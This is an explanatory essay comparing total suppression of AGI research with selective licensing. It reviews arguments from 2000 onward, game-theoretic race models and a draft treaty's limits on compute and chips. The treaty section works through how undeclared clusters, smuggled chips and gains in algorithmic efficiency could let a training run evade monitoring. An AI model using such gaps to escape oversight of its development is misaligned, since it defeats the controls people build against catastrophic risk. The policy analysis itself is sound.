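# Suppressing AGI research by force or curbing only dangerous projects: the arguments compared

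## The two approaches and where they came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs about as well as people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Several companies are trying to build it, and some observers fear that the race will end with a system nobody can control. They disagree about what governments should do. Some favour suppression, which means stopping all AGI research, whoever does it, with penalties or force against those who continue. Others favour selective curbing, which means stopping or restricting only the projects that fail stated criteria and leaving other research alone. Selective curbing usually requires developers to hold a licence before they train or deploy a given kind of AI system.

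The word "general" distinguishes AGI from older programs. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a long survey of the early debate, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) contrast AGI with "narrow" AI, which may match humans at chess or arithmetic but at nothing else. An AGI would handle a wide range of tasks, including new ones. They add that the difference may be less clear than the terms suggest, which matters to anyone drafting a law. Superintelligence is AI substantially better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Sotala and Yampolskiy give several reasons why it might follow soon after AGI. Owners could copy the software onto millions of machines. AGIs could design faster hardware, run on it, and finish the next design sooner. Or an AGI could work out how to build a more intelligent one, which would then do the same.

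A powerful system could be dangerous merely by being indifferent to human survival, even if it wasn't hostile. One careful developer can't remove the danger, since a careless one elsewhere may build the dangerous system anyway. Sotala and Yampolskiy think people often forget that either nearly all AGIs have to be safe, or something has to keep the unsafe ones from doing great harm. Suppression and selective curbing are both attempts to prevent unsafe systems from being built.

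Developers train today's AI systems by running a model on very large amounts of data and adjusting its internal numbers, step by step, until its output improves. Each arithmetic operation is a FLOP, and the total number of FLOP in a training run measures the model's scale. (FLOPS is a measure of speed, operations per second.) The fastest supercomputer of November 2012, which reached about 10¹⁶ operations a second, would have performed a little under 10²³ FLOP in a hundred days. The measure appeals to regulators because they can count FLOP before anybody knows what the finished system can do.

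### What to stop, and by what means

Arguments about suppression and selective curbing often conflate what a government stops with how it stops it. A government can target a whole field or particular projects, and in either case it can withhold grants, pass a law and fine those who break it, cut off trade, sabotage equipment or send in soldiers.

Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, list widely different ways to keep advanced AI from appearing anywhere on Earth. These include a treaty with a UN inspection agency, the closure of the world's chip factories (around 200, by their count), computer viruses, and nuclear strikes on research centres. Turchin and his colleagues call the destructive options impractical and morally unacceptable.

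Bill Joy (2000), a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wanted the world to give up whole fields of research but did not propose enforcing this with arms. James Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, thought such bans hopeless and wanted regulators who could call on military force as a last resort.

| | Without physical force | With physical force |
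|---|---|---|
| **A whole field** | States renounce the research by treaty, inspectors check, and scientists swear not to take part, as Joy proposed. | A coalition of states attacks the laboratories of a country that breaks the ban, a case that Turchin and colleagues describe. |
| **Particular projects** | A review board refuses money to a risky project and lets the others go ahead. | Police shut down a developer who trains without a licence. Between states, an agency of the kind Hughes wanted calls for troops. |

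Opposing air strikes is not in itself a reason to reject a ban. Anyone who favours licences still has to explain what will happen to a developer or country that ignores them. Suppression in the strict sense includes some kind of penalty, so Joy's programme is a ban that stops short of suppression.

Joy recounts the failure of the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946. The plan grew out of a proposal that states hand their nuclear weapons work to an international agency. The historian Richard Rhodes, whom Joy quotes, suggests that Bernard Baruch doomed the plan by insisting on conventional sanctions, though Rhodes also thinks Stalin's government would almost certainly have refused it anyway.

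### The debate from 2000 to 2015

The idea of a ban is older than computers. Sotala and Yampolskiy trace it to the Victorian writer Samuel Butler, who called for "war to the death" on machines before they could destroy humanity. Joy made a modern case for it in an essay that *Wired* magazine published in April 2000. He worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms) and robotics, in which he included machines as intelligent as people. He thought all three could produce things that copy themselves, and that people with the right knowledge could misuse these technologies without rare materials such as uranium. He judged the side effects of proposed defensive shields to be at least as dangerous as the threat. The only option he saw left was what he called relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting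 "our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

Joy's model was the American decision to stop developing biological weapons without waiting for other countries. The United States reasoned that such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy afterwards. Treaties against biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. Joy admitted that verification would be harder for genetics, nanotechnology and robotics than for nuclear weapons. Nuclear tests leave measurable radioactivity, and in 1945 military nuclear work was reasonably separable from commercial work. Companies pursue the newer technologies for the market, and verification gets harder as forbidden work becomes harder to tell from legitimate work. Joy accepted that verification would mean some loss of privacy, looked for new protections for trade secrets, and wanted scientists to adopt a code like the Hippocratic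 oath and to blow the whistle on violations.

The renunciation of biological weapons is a weaker precedent than Joy made it, because states gave up the weapons but kept the science. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that Hughes raised the same objection. Even this narrower renunciation did not hold. Hughes points out that the Soviet Union and several other signatories secretly expanded their weapons programmes after the 1972 treaty.

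The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, answered Joy that October. He shared Joy's fears, and had helped to bring them to his attention, but disputed the breadth of the ban. He argued that nanotechnology is the result of a general trend towards smaller machines, across many firms with different goals, so nobody could cancel it like a single project. In his view, a ban on the whole field would drive the work underground and leave the expertise to the least responsible people, including terrorists, while a ban on bioengineering would deprive cancer patients of future treatments. Kurzweil proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment instead. His example was a guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, under which engineers would forgo any device able to replicate itself in a natural environment. Regulators and computer-assisted police surveillance would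 add protection.

This is an early form of selective curbing. It is attractive partly because its example is easy to judge, since a device either can copy itself in the wild or cannot. Kurzweil offered no equally clear test for a dangerous AI. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, in later work he doubted that regulation and partial relinquishment would be enough for AGI, and hoped that fostering good values in society at large would lead machines to pick them up.

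Hughes argued that bans would fail because the same technologies cure diseases and clean up industry, and because countries need the research to defend themselves against those who cheat. He added that nature also poses catastrophic risks, such as new epidemics, which technology may avert. He welcomed voluntary codes of ethics for engineers but thought them too weak, so he wanted national and transnational agencies that could monitor and verify, with enforcement running "from economic sanctions to military force".

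The closest model was the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear plants, but Hughes's own account of arms control is discouraging. Neither the United States nor Russia would accept inspections of its nuclear sites at any time and place, and the United Nations could not apply enough pressure to make Iraq, Iran or North Korea cooperate with inspectors. He thought AI would be even harder to monitor because it needs no recognisable facility, so surveillance would have to spread through the world's information networks. Hughes conceded that calls for such agencies might sound as quixotic as calls for abolition. But he could argue that, unlike a ban, his approach would let states keep the benefits of the technology in return for admitting inspectors.

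Others preferred to leave the decision to panels of experts. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a proposal by the American judge Richard Posner for a federal board that would forbid research posing an undue risk to human survival, and another by Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox for boards like those that vet medical research in universities. Wilson, whose plan they consider possibly the most detailed, wanted a treaty that would require states to regulate or even temporarily prohibit a line of research once a body of experts found a "reasonable level of concern" about it. Wilson's treaty has elements of both approaches, because the experts would judge each technology on the evidence but could suspend research in a whole field.

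The law professor John McGinnis (2010), in *Accelerating AI*, rejected both bans and heavy regulation. If the United States stopped alone, he argued, hostile states would have more reason to continue. A global agreement would need verification, which had already proved too hard for nuclear weapons, even though they require large plants and involve relatively few technologies. AI can be developed in many ways, and people can do the research in a garage. McGinnis also rejected Joy's oath. He argued that many scientists would refuse it because they do not share Joy's forecast, governments would not let researchers keep it where defence was at stake, and industry would pay them to break it. Even willing scientists could not tell which discoveries would bring AGI closer in the long run.

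McGinnis wanted public money for "friendly" AI, meaning AI that will not decide on its own to harm people. He did not think officials knew enough to specify such a system, or even to define success well enough to offer a prize for it. Panels of computer and cognitive scientists would therefore choose among research proposals, as the National Institutes of Health do in American medicine, with a modest budget at first. If friendly systems stayed ahead of others, they might help to contain them. The plan depends on friendly AI being developed first, and it does not stop careless developers. *Regulation and AI Risk*, a short online overview by Kaj_Sotala, Niremetal and John_Maxwell, reports a related argument that Kaushal and Nolan made in 2015. They argued that rules would give a speed advantage to any project willing to dodge them, so governments should instead fund projects that meet their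 criteria, possibly on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

Much of the case against regulation depends on the possibility that someone could build AGI in a garage. Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that cutting-edge research tends to need large investments, which even modest surveillance might detect. Kaj Sotala and colleagues also cite Scherer, who argued in 2015 that AI could be open to regulation because governments and large corporations were doing more of the work. Later developments have supported Scherer's argument, at least for the largest training runs, which require large data centres.

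Some people who were trying to build AGI raised a different doubt. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) favoured building AGI in the open as an alternative to either throttling its development or plunging ahead recklessly. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, they argued that no clear line divides AGI from narrow AI and that attempts to draw one have failed. Governments would have to restrict something they could not define, and that had obvious economic benefits across many industries, to prevent a speculative harm. Goertzel and Pitt thought regulation might have to wait for an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that showed the public that AGI was possible, and that AGI might then arrive before any treaty.

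The problem of definition is different for licences and bans. A licensing authority has to distinguish between individual projects. A ban can be broad enough that it is fairly sure to cover AGI, but it then stops a lot of harmless work as well.

Sotala and Yampolskiy favored regulation, though without much enthusiasm. They saw great difficulties in it, but states had brought many technologies under international rules, and they considered an AGI arms race one of the worst possible scenarios. They were therefore "generally supportive" of regulation but unsure which kind would work best. They did not consider relinquishment viable, because they thought it had many of the same problems to a greater extent and that no society had permanently given up a comparable general-purpose technology. Their preference is not very surprising, since Yampolskiy had himself proposed review boards. Their historical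 argument applies only to giving up a technology permanently. A ban that lasts only until researchers can show the technology is safe needs a separate assessment. They mentioned a proposal for a temporary ban but did not assess it separately from a permanent one.

In 2015 they thought AGI regulation was unlikely in the near future, because mainstream academics did not see AGI as a serious threat. In 2019 Turchin and colleagues wrote that not many people argued for a global ban. By 2026 AI models had begun to reason through complex problems and act as agents, and leading scientists were calling for legal limits. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio,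 two of the best-known researchers in the field, signed it. In September 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit the development of superintelligence, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced one in the US Congress. No government has enacted such a ban.

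## Why competition raises risk and what fewer competitors would change

Supporters of suppression and of selective curbing both believe that developers in a race take risks they would avoid if they were alone. Economists and game theorists have built simple mathematical models to find out when this is true, and whether it would help to have fewer competitors, friendlier ones, or someone who punishes the reckless. The models contain almost no data about real laboratories. They work out the consequences of a set of assumptions, and when two models give different results, it is usually because they start from different assumptions.

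### A race in which safety costs speed

The best-known model is in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report published in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and only the winning team's safety level affects the outcome. That level is the probability that all goes well, so a winner with a safety level of 0.3 has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

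A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's safe AI is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

The equilibrium depends on whether the teams know everyone's capability, only their own, or nobody's, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought the last condition was close to the situation in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which route would lead to it.

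In the public-information case, suppose the leading team has a capability of 0.8, the second team has 0.6, and enmity is at its maximum. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its score would be 0.3, and the second team could overtake it with a safety level just under 0.3. The second team would do so, because losing is worth nothing to it and overtaking would give it almost a 30% chance of success. The leader would therefore have to cut its own safety to 0.2, the size of its lead. At that level, the second team could win only by dropping every precaution and making disaster certain, so the leader wins with an 80% chance of disaster.

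With less enmity, the second team has less reason to take risks, so the leader can choose a higher safety level, equal to its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If e were 0.5 in this example, the leader could choose 0.4.

To get an average risk, let each team's capability be a random number between 0 and 1. The capabilities of n teams divide that range into n + 1 gaps, which are equally long on average, so the best team's expected lead over the second is 1/(n + 1). At full enmity this is also the expected safety level, so the expected risk of disaster is n/(n + 1), or 67% with two teams, 75% with three and 83% with five. The best team tends to be more capable in a larger field, but its lead tends to be smaller because the second team is also more capable.

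The other two conditions have their own formulas. Let µ be the top of the range of capabilities, which is 1 in the example. Teams that know nothing all choose a safety level of µ/(en). At that level, the extra chance of winning that a team would get from slightly less safety is exactly offset by the extra risk in the races it would have won anyway. A team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses x/(en − e + 1), so weak teams take the largest risks. Safety again can't exceed 1. With µ at 1, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

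| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Under public information, halving the enmity among five teams lowers the risk about as much as removing three of them. If sabotage or air strikes eliminated three of five teams but raised enmity between the survivors from 0.5 to 1, the risk would stay at 67%.

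A larger µ makes skill matter more relative to corner-cutting. With µ at 5, full enmity and public information, the risk falls to 19% with two teams and 39% with five. Fewer teams are safer, with one exception. When µ is high and teams know only their own capability, a winner cuts corners only if it is weak, and five teams are unlikely to all be weak at once. With µ at 5 and e at 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Armstrong and colleagues still think that splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations. They recommend encouraging teams to merge, building trust and agreeing on common aims.

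The model gives only limited support to a ban because it assumes that any team willing to go slowly can be completely safe. Under that assumption, a single team with no rivals would be perfectly safe. But many supporters of a ban think nobody yet knows how to build a safe superintelligence at any speed. If they are right, reducing the number of teams to one would remove the pressure to hurry but not the danger of the technology itself.

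### Fewer firms, fewer chips or a common speed limit

Several models from 2026 separate the number of competitors from other things a government could limit. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total is spread over more firms, more of it goes to speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a certain number, all the firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Wioletta Dziuda explained why in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three authors work. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

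Extra resources, such as computing power, always bring AGI sooner in this model. They increase the risk in a crowded market but reduce it when there are few firms, because those firms spend part of the extra resources on safety. A cap on chips could therefore increase the risk if a government had already cut the field to two or three developers. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

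Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a similar race. In the main scenario, three labs each spend half their computing power on making AI more capable. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. The chance is 53% with two labs and 81% with four or five. For this comparison, Gan assumes that extra labs add no danger if every lab keeps to the same pace, so the whole increase comes from each lab racing harder. The 75% is itself an assumption, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the comparisons are more informative than the individual percentages.

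Removing one lab helps much less than a speed limit that binds all three. The pace that would be best for the labs as a group stretches the 18 months to 69 and cuts the risk to 6%. It leaves 0.06% of computing power for capability research, which is close to a halt. A common rule that can add at most a year cuts the risk only to 47%. So Gan's model gives some support to those who want a near-total stop, at least for a few years, even though it counts only the labs' own stakes and not everyone else's losses.

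The benefit of delay comes from safety research, which continues during the slowdown and makes each later system less dangerous. If that research didn't make systems safer, slowing down in Gan's model would only prolong the time people live with dangerous ones. A ban that also stopped the safety research, or scattered the people who do it, would lose most of the benefit.

In the model, requiring precautions without limiting speed also leaves most of the risk in place. In September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and outside audits. To estimate the most that such measures might achieve, Gan raises the share of computing power every lab devotes to safety from 5% to 25%. The labs respond by racing faster, since speed has become less dangerous, and the risk falls only from 75% to 54%. With the same safety share and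 a common speed limit, it falls to 4%. A licence that tests only for precautions would probably have the same problem, because it would not reduce the reward for arriving first.

One lab also can't reduce the risk much on its own. If a single lab slows to the ideal common pace, its two rivals reduce their research from 50% of computing power to 35%, and the risk drops to 57%. That drop is 27% of the reduction that a binding rule would bring. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful, and expect that if a firm credibly commits to going slowly, its competitors will slow down too. Gan agrees that they would slow somewhat, but finds that rivals may speed up in response to a small act of restraint if the prize is modest compared with what they already have at stake.

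### Whether rivals would stop by themselves

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that fear of a catastrophe won't stop competitors from racing, even if it would ruin all of them. The loss from a catastrophe appears in every player's payoff in the same way, so it cancels out when a player compares waiting with going ahead. Players then race as if the risk weren't there, however large it is. This holds only if a player faces the same catastrophe whether it waits or not. That is roughly true of a small developer among many, whose restraint would change little, but much less true of a leading developer, which may remove much of the danger by stopping.

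Two papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh make the danger depend on how far the leader has gone. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose their speed at every moment while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. The firms are in danger only while the leader's technology is ahead of that knowledge. When the hazard is low, the firms race. When it is high, racing can't last, and each firm waits for safety to catch up. In between, both patterns are stable, and the firms' expectations of each other determine which one they settle into. Faster safety progress and more patient firms make waiting more likely. The firms care only about their own profits, and no government is involved.

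In the middle range, a government might need to do little more than reassure each firm that the other has slowed down. But these results assume that both firms know and agree on the size of the hazard. Real developers disagree widely about it, and one that thinks the hazard is small will act as it would in the low-hazard case.

A third paper, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), is also relatively optimistic. It models two countries, a frontrunner and a laggard, that each choose between a moratorium and a race. Racing improves a country's chance of winning but lowers its safety, from 1 (complete safety) to 0.85 in the main version. The loser of a safe race receives 1 minus the winner's advantage, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. If that advantage is small, a country gains little by racing and takes a real risk.

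The newer models contradict *Racing to the precipice* about information. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, restraint becomes harder when firms can hide their latest systems for a while, since a firm that breaks the truce can build a longer lead before its rival reacts. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once, so knowing that a rival is close only makes them cut corners, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other and answer restraint with restraint. Fudenberg and Koh's model is closer to a race that lasts for years, and it supports the case for inspection. It also suggests a drawback of bans that drive research underground, as Kurzweil feared they would, because hidden rivals can't reassure one another.

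In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) looked at firms that cannot restart once they stop. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If they find out too slowly, they can keep racing until disaster strikes. Each firm may also suspect that the other is the kind that never stops. When trust is low enough, disaster is certain in every equilibrium. At middling levels of trust, better monitoring can at first make things worse, because each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Stopping first becomes worthwhile again only when detection is fast enough.

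Gan similarly concludes that when all labs obey a common speed limit, their relative positions stay the same, so a lab that secretly speeds up still improves its odds of winning. Publishing every discovery immediately would remove that temptation, since nobody could get ahead. But real publications come late and incomplete, and foreign rivals read them too.

### Punishing unsafe developers

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses a different kind of model, from evolutionary game theory, to study when outsiders should interfere at all. Players copy whoever is doing well instead of calculating the best move. Two teams compete over many rounds of development. In each round, a team acts either safely, which costs money, or unsafely, which costs nothing and makes it faster by a factor s. Each round brings a little income, and the first team to finish wins a large prize. A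 team that was always unsafe has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its winnings.

Suppose two teams are in a short race where the prize matters far more than the income along the way. Unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast but have a 60% risk of a setback that loses them their winnings. If both teams are safe, they share the prize, and each has an average payoff of 1. If only one is unsafe, it wins the whole prize 1.5 times as fast, which would be worth 3, but it keeps its winnings only 40% of the time, so its payoff is 1.2. The safe team gets almost nothing. If both are unsafe, each gets 0.6. Each team therefore gains by being unsafe, whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if they had both been safe.

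In general, the teams do better if all are safe when p is above 1 − 1/s. But safe behaviour spreads by imitation only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s). These two boundaries create three zones, shown here for s = 1.5:

| Zone | Risk of a setback | Best for the teams as a group | What teams end up doing | Effect of regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Below 33% | Unsafe, fast development | Unsafe | Harmful |
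| Dilemma | 33% to 78% | Safe development | Unsafe | Helpful |
| Compliance | Above 78% | Safe development | Safe | Unnecessary |

With more teams, the dilemma zone grows and the compliance zone disappears, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one reckless team, which then wins. So here too, fewer competitors mean less need for regulation. In a short race, it doesn't help if teams start out safe and then copy their opponent's last move, although this strategy often sustains cooperation in other games. In a long race, where income along the way matters more than the distant prize, teams can be too cautious for their own good, and Han and colleagues find that less monitoring would sometimes leave them better off.

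The innovation zone includes a 30% chance of "disaster" because disaster here means that a team loses its winnings. Han and colleagues report that the zones for a short race stay the same when the teams share the setback, but even then the most they can lose is their winnings. That limit on losses may be reasonable for an ordinary commercial product. If the setback is a catastrophe for people outside the race, the risk would have to be far lower for fast and unsafe development to be best, so the model can't show that rules against such a catastrophe would be excessive.

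*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up, adds teams that always act safely and punish any team that was unsafe in the previous round. Punishment slows both the offender and the punisher. It reduces unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone, most of all when it slows the offender a lot and the punisher only a little. Harsh punishment can work even when it is inefficient. In the case that comes closest to suppression in any of these models, punishment slows both sides by at least the offender's full speed, so the race never finishes and punishers have the advantage over unsafe teams throughout the dilemma zone.

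But in the innovation zone, very efficient punishers do harm by driving out fast developers who were benefiting everyone, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. Rewards, which speed up teams that behaved safely, don't have this side effect, although in the dilemma zone they usually reduce unsafe behaviour less than punishment does. These results support using rewards while the level of risk is unclear, and strong sanctions when it is known early to be high, as with new aircraft and medicines.

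In the models, an unsafe team in a short race carries on even if it loses a round's income when it is caught, because the prize is so much larger. Fines on current revenue would therefore probably have little effect on a company that expects to win the market for AGI. Suspending a training run may work better because it would delay the company.

Slowing a company down could also make it more reckless once the penalty ends. These models can't capture that effect because their unsafe teams never change their behaviour in response to punishment. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) studied a similar race and found that falling behind made players more likely to choose unsafe development. Real companies might react the same way. In that game, when players are either always safe or always unsafe, only unsafe development is stable if the maximum risk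 of a setback is below about 52%, and only safe development is stable if it is above about 92%. In between, both are stable, much as in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extended the race to more than two companies and had language models play it. The language models chose more extreme policies than people do, so simulations with them are a poor substitute for studying human decisions.

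These models support punishing only teams that act unsafely. Careful teams can continue their work, whereas suppression would require punishing anyone who does AI research. But conditions in the models are unusually favourable to the punishers, because unsafe teams can't hide or move abroad and safe teams are never mistaken for unsafe ones.

Han and colleagues also assume that punishers act only for safety. They mention that reasons for slowing a competitor "may also be nefarious", and give the example of cyber-attacks to gain a speed advantage, but they leave such cases out. A government with its own AI industry would gain from slowing a foreign laboratory whether or not the laboratory was dangerous. The targeted country would have trouble telling whether the motive was safety or competitive advantage, and if it assumed the latter, its hostility could undo part of what the punishment had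 achieved.

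## How a ban on the whole line of research would work

Joy wanted scientists to give up whole fields of research but left most of the details of checking compliance to others. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, work out those details for AI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty of fifteen articles. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits how much computation anyone may use to train an AI, tracks AI chips, and forbids research that would let developers do more with less computation. The ban would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

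The treaty's stated aim is to prevent superintelligence, but it would also stop AGI. Scher and colleagues want the halt to begin before anyone builds an AGI that can automate AI research, because such a system might quickly produce a superintelligence. Companies could keep running their existing AI systems and could develop AI for particular uses such as self-driving cars or medical diagnosis.

### Limits on training

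The treaty defines superintelligence as an AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors couldn't apply that test to a system that doesn't exist yet, so the treaty treats anyone who trains a model beyond the permitted limits without authorisation as trying to build a superintelligence, whatever their real purpose. The limits are compute thresholds, amounts of training computation above which a legal duty or prohibition applies.

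| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No permission or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers submit their code and data in advance, use only techniques from an approved list, and need the consent of both American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, apart from special exceptions for uses such as medicine |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that existed before the treaty | Prohibited |

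The upper limit is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by the middle of that year developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴. Anyone can download many of these models, and copies that people already have can't be withdrawn by treaty. The separate limit on further training is meant to stop people from improving these models substantially.

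Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a system can do, but they settled for limiting computation because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They chose a cautious threshold because one set too high could be disastrous, and they describe their numbers as guesses that negotiators would have to revise.

### Finding and watching the chips

To keep people from secretly exceeding the limit on training, the treaty would require owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. The H100 is an AI chip from the American company Nvidia, and the treaty measures other chips against it. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals.

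The number 16 comes from a calculation of how fast the chips can train a model. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic and twice as many in less precise 8-bit arithmetic. Chips in a training run rarely work at full speed, so Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic at half the maximum, which is again 989 trillion. Sixteen chips then perform 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They need 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, to reach 10²² FLOP, and a hundred times as long, or two years, to reach 10²⁴. An undeclared cluster of this size could do a small run that should have been monitored, but a prohibited run would be impractically slow.

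The same calculation for other sizes shows why the treaty starts with the largest clusters:

| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | When authorities should have registered clusters of this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
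| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

Under the timetable in an appendix, the authorities would reach all but the largest clusters at about the time an owner who started on the first day could finish a prohibited run. This timetable conflicts with the treaty's text, which gives governments 120 days to declare every cluster above the limit.

The two-year margin also applies only to new models. By the same arithmetic, sixteen H100s would take 73 days to reach 10²³ FLOP, the limit on further training of existing models. Secretly improving a powerful public model would therefore be much harder to stop in time than secretly training one from scratch.

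Large data centres are easy to find. A site with more than 10,000 H100 chips takes up a lot of land, gives off heat that satellites can detect and needs heavy power lines. Inspectors might also visit aluminium smelters, which use similar amounts of electricity, to check that nobody has turned them into data centres. Smaller clusters leave fewer traces, so the authorities would have to rely on sales records, compulsory declarations, informants and sting operations against smugglers. Scher and colleagues are fairly confident that clusters of 10,000 chips could be found, unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect difficulties below 100. They think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If somebody connected even 100,000 of them, the chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in three hours.

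New chips would be easier to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest features. Inspectors would follow each AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre. The coalition would normally refuse to sell chips to countries outside the treaty, and it could cap yearly production to prevent members from stockpiling them. China is developing its own supply chain, which would complicate this, but Scher and colleagues still consider it feasible.

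Inspectors would also have to know what the chips are doing. Owners could use them for inference (running a finished model) but not for large training runs. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slow cables would obstruct training but still permit inference. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use, and rerun some of an owner's declared jobs to check that the results match. If they still couldn't tell what a set of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch it off. Monitoring devices inside the chips might eventually replace most visits, but Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that secure versions were two to five years away.

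In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models could do little to advance AI research themselves, so inspectors needed to watch only for training. They warned that once models could automate much of that research, a treaty would also have to control inference, which would be more intrusive. AI companies now give their models a growing share of their research work, so a treaty signed today would probably need controls on inference from the start.

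The rules for surprise inspections are another weakness. A government would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, but only after the treaty's Executive Council had unanimously approved the visit. At first the council's only members would be the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of its own territory. To compensate, the treaty relies on satellites, each side's intelligence services, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Those may work well, but in Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms that learn too slowly what their rivals are doing can keep racing until a disaster happens. Two governments that distrust each other would have the same problem, and a veto over inspections would make it worse.

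### Why the ban includes research

A limit on hardware alone would weaken every year, because developers keep finding algorithms that produce the same abilities with less computation. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 243 in five years, and a system that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10²¹. That is below the level at which monitoring starts, and sixteen H100s could do it in three days.

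*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates the rate at about sixfold a year. Over five years, that would cut the compute needed for the same system by a factor of 6⁵, or 7,776, to 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Sixteen H100s could do that in a little over two hours, and one could do it in a day and a half.

To keep the same assurance, inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller clusters. The limit would have to drop from sixteen chips to one in two and a half years if the requirement fell threefold a year, or in about a year and a half if it fell sixfold a year. Eventually the authorities would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues think may be impossible and would be wrong in any case. McGinnis's objection about research in garages would then apply again.

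Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation required about sevenfold, or roughly two years of ordinary progress. Another advance of that size, or a different kind of AI that needs far less computation than current methods, could undermine the treaty with little warning.

The threefold and sixfold estimates cover a period in which companies were spending heavily on research and had more chips for experiments every year. A hardware limit would probably slow progress somewhat even if research stayed legal, because researchers test their ideas by training models. But for a ban to last for decades, progress would have to be very slow. The upper threshold is a hundred times the lower one, so if efficiency improved by more than about 26% a year, unmonitored training could produce a system at the upper threshold within twenty years.

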